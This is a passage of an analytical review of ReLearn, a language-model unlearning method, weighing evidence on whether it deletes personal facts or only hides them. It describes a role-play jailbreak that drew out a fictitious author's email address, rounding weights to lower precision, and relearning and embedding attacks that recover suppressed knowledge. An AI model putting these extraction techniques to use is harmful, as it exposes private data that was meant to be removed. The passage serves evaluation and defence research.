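The tables also lack a retrained model, so we can't tell what KFR ideal unlearning would get. It might be below 1.00, since a model that had never seen the facts could still guess a few entities correctly. Dorna and colleagues did test a retrained model. On their scale, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge, it scored 0.31 and NPO scored 0.52, so more forgetting does not always bring a model closer to the goal.

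### A later re-test

Cong and colleagues later tested ReLearn again, as a baseline for their own method, Decouple to Forget (D2F). D2F splits each original answer into separate facts and uses a language model to replace only the sensitive ones. For example, "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" becomes "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa works in a technical field". D2F then trains the model to prefer the edited answer to the original, alongside both retain-set terms. These are the results for Llama-2:

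| Benchmark | Method and source | KFR | KRR | ROUGE-L on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | ReLearn, Xu and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | ReLearn, Cong and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| | D2F, Cong and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| KnowUnDo | ReLearn, Xu and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | ReLearn, Cong and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| | D2F, Cong and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

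The KnowUnDo results are fairly close to the originals, but on TOFU, ROUGE-L on the retain questions is less than half the original. The drop is hard to explain, because Cong and colleagues list the same learning rate and number of passes as Xu and colleagues, and ReLearn trains directly on the retain answers, which the vanilla model already reproduces almost word for word. They may have used a different model to write the substitute answers, but that should have little effect on the retain questions, which are about other authors.

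The ReLearn paper also tests a simple alternative on TOFU, fine-tuning the model on the original answers with the sensitive words blanked out. This alternative had a KFR of 0.63, compared with 0.92 for ReLearn in the same tests. This is some evidence that training on fully rewritten answers works better for forgetting than training on redacted ones.

They object to ReLearn's evasive filler, so they changed GPT-4o's instructions to give such answers low relevance scores. On TOFU's forget questions, ReLearn scored 3.63 and D2F scored 4.20. But their three human raters found the two methods' answers about equally relevant on 50 forget questions, giving ReLearn 2.90 out of 3 and D2F 2.86. The gap was much larger on 50 retain questions, where ReLearn got 1.97 and D2F got 2.96.

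Some of the numbers in the re-test must be either wrong or reused. For GA on TOFU, ten of the twelve figures exactly match one of the 2025 runs, including perplexities of 2.84 and 7.10. A new run with randomly sampled answers would be very unlikely to reproduce them, especially as GPT-4o had new instructions for rating relevance. ReLearn's four perplexity and LS figures on KnowUnDo are also identical to the 2025 values, and the same four appear in the TOFU results for a different method.

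Cong and colleagues say they use the published formula for LS, which has a maximum of 0.6, but they report 0.73 for D2F on TOFU's retain questions. They also report 0.72 for another method with a perplexity of about 15,000, which should bring its LS close to zero. When they test D2F without its preference term, they report a KFR of 0.70, even though the loss they describe would then contain only the retain-set terms, which don't train the model to forget anything. These errors make the re-test weak evidence that ReLearn retains less than Xu and colleagues found, or that D2F is better.

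## Does ReLearn remove knowledge or hide it?

KFR measures only what a model writes in reply to a question. A model could score well and still hold the facts it was meant to forget in its weights, where a different prompt or further training might bring them out. ReLearn withstood two changes in test conditions better than GA and NPO. But those tests were mild, and there is good reason to suspect that ReLearn hides at least some facts without deleting them.

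### Lower precision and a role-play prompt

In tests on KnowUnDo, Xu and colleagues first changed the weights' number format from float16 to bfloat16. Both formats take 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of numbers with less precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring float16 values are about 0.000015 apart, and neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.00005, rounding to bfloat16 can undo the change.

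One prompt was an unfinished sentence about where Sven Eriksson, a fictitious author, lives. The GA model repeated "at" in float16 but gave his street address in bfloat16. The NPO model produced a jumble of numbers and names in float16 and the same address in bfloat16. In both formats, ReLearn's completion mentioned only "a notable location" in a European city.

The second test was a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, in this case by having the model play an amoral character who never refuses. When the question about contacting Priya Gupta was put inside this prompt, the NPO model gave her email address and the GA model gave a garbled one. The ReLearn model replied that fans could use "her official email channel".

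Cong and colleagues ran both kinds of test on TOFU. The table shows the relative change in KFR, so a negative number means the model revealed more.

| Test | Method | Xu and colleagues, KnowUnDo | Cong and colleagues, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 to bfloat16 | GA | −9.7% | −10.0% (1.00 to 0.90) |
| | NPO | −18.2% | −17.9% (0.95 to 0.78) |
| | ReLearn | +1.4% | +1.1% (0.92 to 0.93) |
| Role-play jailbreak | GA | −5.0% | −5.0% (1.00 to 0.95) |
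| | NPO | −9.1% | −9.5% (0.95 to 0.86) |
| | ReLearn | +6.9% | +6.5% (0.92 to 0.98) |

Cong and colleagues write that ReLearn degrades under the jailbreak, but their figures show no extra leakage. KFR rose, and ROUGE-L on forget questions fell from 0.27 to 0.24. Answer quality did drop slightly, with fluency on forget questions going from 3.87 to 3.82 and KRR from 0.82 to 0.80.

The two columns are very similar, even though the benchmarks and the wording of the jailbreaks differ. This may be a coincidence, but other figures in the re-test match the 2025 paper exactly, so the second column adds little independent support.

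The precision test also put the baselines at a disadvantage. Both included SURE, which is meant to protect against this kind of rounding. SURE's full name specifies a large learning rate, yet Xu and colleagues ran it at 0.000005, the lowest of the four rates they tried and half of ReLearn's. ReLearn probably also made many more weight updates, because its dataset was larger. It may have survived the rounding simply because its training changed the weights more.

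ReLearn's advantage here is stability, not fewer leaks. If the percentages apply to the scores in the main results, KFR in bfloat16 was about 0.90 for GA, 0.81 for NPO and 0.89 for ReLearn.

Xu and colleagues conclude that ReLearn maintains and even strengthens the original model's resistance to jailbreaks. But the original model gives Gupta's address to anyone who asks, so it had no resistance to maintain on this question. The jailbreak is also poorly suited to testing ReLearn, because it instructs the model not to refuse, and a ReLearn model already gives vague answers instead of refusing.

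A harder test would give the model the opening words of the original answer, right up to the secret, and let it continue. ReLearn's reply to the jailbreak begins with the same seven words as the vanilla answer and diverges just before the email address. The Eriksson prompt is a milder test of this kind. ReLearn passed it, though its training includes sentence completions.

### Looking inside the model

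Xu and colleagues also looked for the facts in the model's internal activity. Llama-2-7b processes text through 32 layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. Researchers can decode an earlier layer's output in a similar way to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there.

They did this for a prompt about the mailing address of Carlos Rivera, another fictitious author. The words decoded from the vanilla model included general ones, such as "address" and "location", as well as "Colomb", which is part of the answer. In the ReLearn model, the middle and later layers produced "located", "address" and "Carlos", but nothing from the answer. The NPO model produced "address" before layer 20 and "at" from there on. Xu and colleagues also measured how far each layer's predictions were from the final ones. The distance changed gradually in the vanilla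 and ReLearn models and abruptly after GA and NPO.

This is reasonable evidence that ReLearn leaves the normal processing of a question more intact, but much weaker evidence that it deletes knowledge. The readout covers one question at one position in the text and shows the words the model is close to writing. The ReLearn model is about to write something vague, so we would expect vague words there whether or not the address remains in the weights. The readout also would not show a fact that takes a different prompt to bring out.

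The second analysis plots the connections inside the network that contribute most to an output. At a threshold of 0.06, the vanilla, GA and NPO models had similar plots, while ReLearn had fewer connections involving sensitive entities. At 0.08, the plots for vanilla and ReLearn were empty, but GA and NPO still had connections tied to the wording of the question. Xu and colleagues infer that GA and NPO act on question patterns, whereas ReLearn weakens the connections to the entities.

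The vanilla model can answer the question even though its plot is empty, so missing connections don't necessarily mean missing knowledge. The ReLearn plot at 0.06 may be thinner only because the output contains no sensitive entities.

Cong and colleagues report a broader measure, the mutual information between the sensitive attributes and the model's outputs, which is how much the outputs reveal about the attributes. It fell from 0.92 in the vanilla model to 0.11 after ReLearn, compared with 0.18 for their own method. This measure is also based on what the model writes, so it can't show whether a fact was deleted or hidden.

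ReLearn's use of LoRA raises a more basic doubt. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), argues that LoRA cannot truly erase knowledge because it freezes the original weights. This is clearly right if the developer keeps the LoRA matrices in a separate file, because anyone who removes that file gets back the vanilla model and its secrets. The same is true of the GA and NPO models in the ReLearn paper.

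The argument is weaker if the developer adds the correction to the weights and releases only the sum. Any fine-tuned model equals its original weights plus some change, so freezing the original weights doesn't by itself prove that the fact survives. For KnowUnDo, Xu and colleagues apparently taught the model the facts with LoRA matrices the same size as the correction, which could in principle cancel them exactly. But ReLearn's loss rewards vague answers however the model produces them, so it doesn't steer training towards that cancellation.

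### The obfuscation objection

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, list ReLearn among methods that add knowledge to a model instead of removing it. They call this obfuscation, and describe it in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. If five answers are equally likely, $H$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. If the model puts all its probability on one answer, $H$ is zero, whether that answer is right or wrong.

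After true unlearning, a model should be about as uncertain as one that never saw the fact. If training instead teaches the model that a man born in Rantzau was born in Berlin, the probability moves from one town to the other and the entropy stays low. Sun and colleagues argue that the model also keeps the link to Rantzau, so it could give that answer again when a question rules out Berlin.

They tested this by trying to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta, forget real people who have Wikipedia pages. For obfuscation, they used WHP+, which takes generated passages about other people, swaps in the name of the person to forget, and trains the model on the result. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person. Each of the 238 test questions had five options, including the right answer and one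 false answer from the WHP+ training data.

| Model | Correct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 37% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 19% | 1.61 |
| Random guessing | 20% | 1.61 |

Sun and colleagues did not run these tests on ReLearn. They also tested NPO, but only on open-ended questions, because NPO had damaged the model too much.

The WHP+ average combines very different scores on the five pairs of people tested. WHP+ came close to chance on two pairs, including one on which the original model had answered everything correctly. On another pair it scored 72%, well above the original model's 49%. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model the right answers, so something other than surviving knowledge must have contributed to that score.

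Yes-or-no questions gave a less clear result. WHP+ answered yes to every question about the people it was meant to forget, so its answers didn't distinguish true statements from false ones. DF-MCQ said yes to 78% of the true statements and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones. That gap could be chance, since there were only 23 true statements, but the test doesn't show that WHP+ remembers more than DF-MCQ.

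DF-MCQ also had an advantage on the multiple-choice test because it trains on that format. It learns to spread probability evenly over the options, just as ReLearn learns to give vague answers, so high entropy on these questions doesn't prove that DF-MCQ deleted anything. Its results on open-ended questions are better evidence, because it answered that it had no information 93% of the time even though its training loss contains no refusals.

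ReLearn's defenders could fairly object to the entropy argument that ReLearn doesn't teach rival facts, so the Berlin example doesn't apply to it. For example, a statement that people can reach Isabella Marquez through "an electronic messaging system" gives no false address to compete with the real one. But this might make ReLearn more vulnerable to multiple-choice questions. WHP+ put 29% of its probability on the false answer from its training, which drew some away from the truth. ReLearn teaches no such false answer, and a model can't reply vaguely when every option is specific.

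Sun and colleagues also concede that there is "no clear boundary" between the two categories. They suggest that with enough different false answers, it would be easier for a model to drop the original link than to memorise all the alternatives. They think this is impractical for open-ended questions, which have too many possible answers. ReLearn uses about eight examples per fact, far fewer than this would take.

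Other researchers classify these methods differently. Sun and colleagues call NPO an early form of obfuscation, whereas Ren and colleagues count it among the methods that aim at removal. Ren and colleagues class training on refusals or incorrect answers as suppression, and ReLearn probably belongs there too. But they stress that methods that aim at removal don't always achieve it, and they describe one attack that recovered 54% of the knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten. If ReLearn only hides facts, GA and NPO may well do the same.

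### Recovery through later training

If a fact is still in the weights, further training on data that doesn't contain it may bring it back, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this on TOFU, with the names of certain authors as the facts to forget. After unlearning, they trained the models further on either other questions about the same authors or questions in the same format about different authors' names.

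The second set brought back more of the forgotten names, which means similar wording mattered more than a shared subject. A retrained model recovered none from either set, so the names must have come from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

The repetitive wording of TOFU's answers explains this. Many begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and GA and NPO suppress this phrase more than the name that follows. Training on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name again. When Yoon and colleagues gave an unlearned model the opening of the answer, it produced the correct name about 90% of the time without further training. This is consistent with the circuit plots, which suggest that GA and NPO act on patterns of wording.

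Two of their other findings suggest opposite answers for ReLearn. Like ReLearn, refusal training teaches a new response. Models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner than GA and NPO models did, but recovered nearly all of them after very little further training. But paraphrasing the forget questions before unlearning, as ReLearn does, made the names much harder to recover after GA. With enough unlearning, the names did not return, and supplying the start of the answer no longer recovered them either.

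ReLearn seems closer to refusal training than to the paraphrasing experiment. In that experiment, the original answers stayed in the training data and GA lowered their probability, including the names in them. Varying the questions made it harder for the model to succeed by suppressing only a stock phrase. ReLearn drops the original answers, so its paraphrases can't directly lower the probability of the secret. They may still help the model give vague answers to new wordings of a question. Those answers are also more varied than a stock refusal, which could make them harder to train away. Whether that is enough to prevent relearning is an open question.

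Yoon and colleagues did not test ReLearn. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues report training a ReLearn model further on harmless data to see whether the facts return. The closest test in either paper gives the model hints about a fact over several turns of conversation, and Cong and colleagues ran it only on their own method.

### When a recovery test teaches the answer

Recovering a fact doesn't always mean that the model still had it. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some tests add substantial new information to the model, which reteaches it what it had forgotten. They also found that results vary a lot between tasks. Unlearning can therefore look worse or better than it is. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible and take into account the task people will use the model for.

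Ren and colleagues describe attacks that adjust the numbers representing the prompt inside the model until it produces a chosen answer. These attacks can make a model output facts it has never seen, so their success is weak evidence that knowledge remains after unlearning.

The best safeguard is to run the same test on a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues did this, which makes their evidence of surviving knowledge fairly strong. Sun and colleagues did not, and their multiple-choice questions listed the right answer among the options. They acknowledge that a name may suggest a nationality, so even a model that had never read about a person might guess the birthplace more than 20% of the time. Part of the 37% for WHP+ could come from such guesses.

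This problem would be easy to avoid when testing ReLearn, because making a retrained model for TOFU takes little compute. Researchers could test both models with the same multiple-choice questions and answer openings, and give both the same further training. If the ReLearn model recovered more than the retrained model, that would suggest it had kept some of the knowledge.

### Is hiding enough?

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the fact is gone. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough to keep a model from giving harmful information, whereas data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. ReLearn's main example, a person's contact details, belongs to the second case.

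Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether unlearning should remove knowledge or hide it. In their introduction, they call for removing unauthorised knowledge from a model's parameters, but in an appendix they set the goal for personal data as complete suppression, with no leaks even under attack. ReLearn doesn't meet the second standard either. Its KFR of 0.88 on KnowUnDo means about one answer in eight failed the forgetting test even without an attack.

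Whether a hidden fact stays hidden also depends on how people can access the model. If a company only lets people ask questions, it can add filters and watch for attempts to extract private details, which may keep the fact hidden. If it releases the weights, anyone can train the model further. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model on its own servers could reject training data that mentions the person concerned, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless-looking data with similar sentence structure would be much harder to catch.
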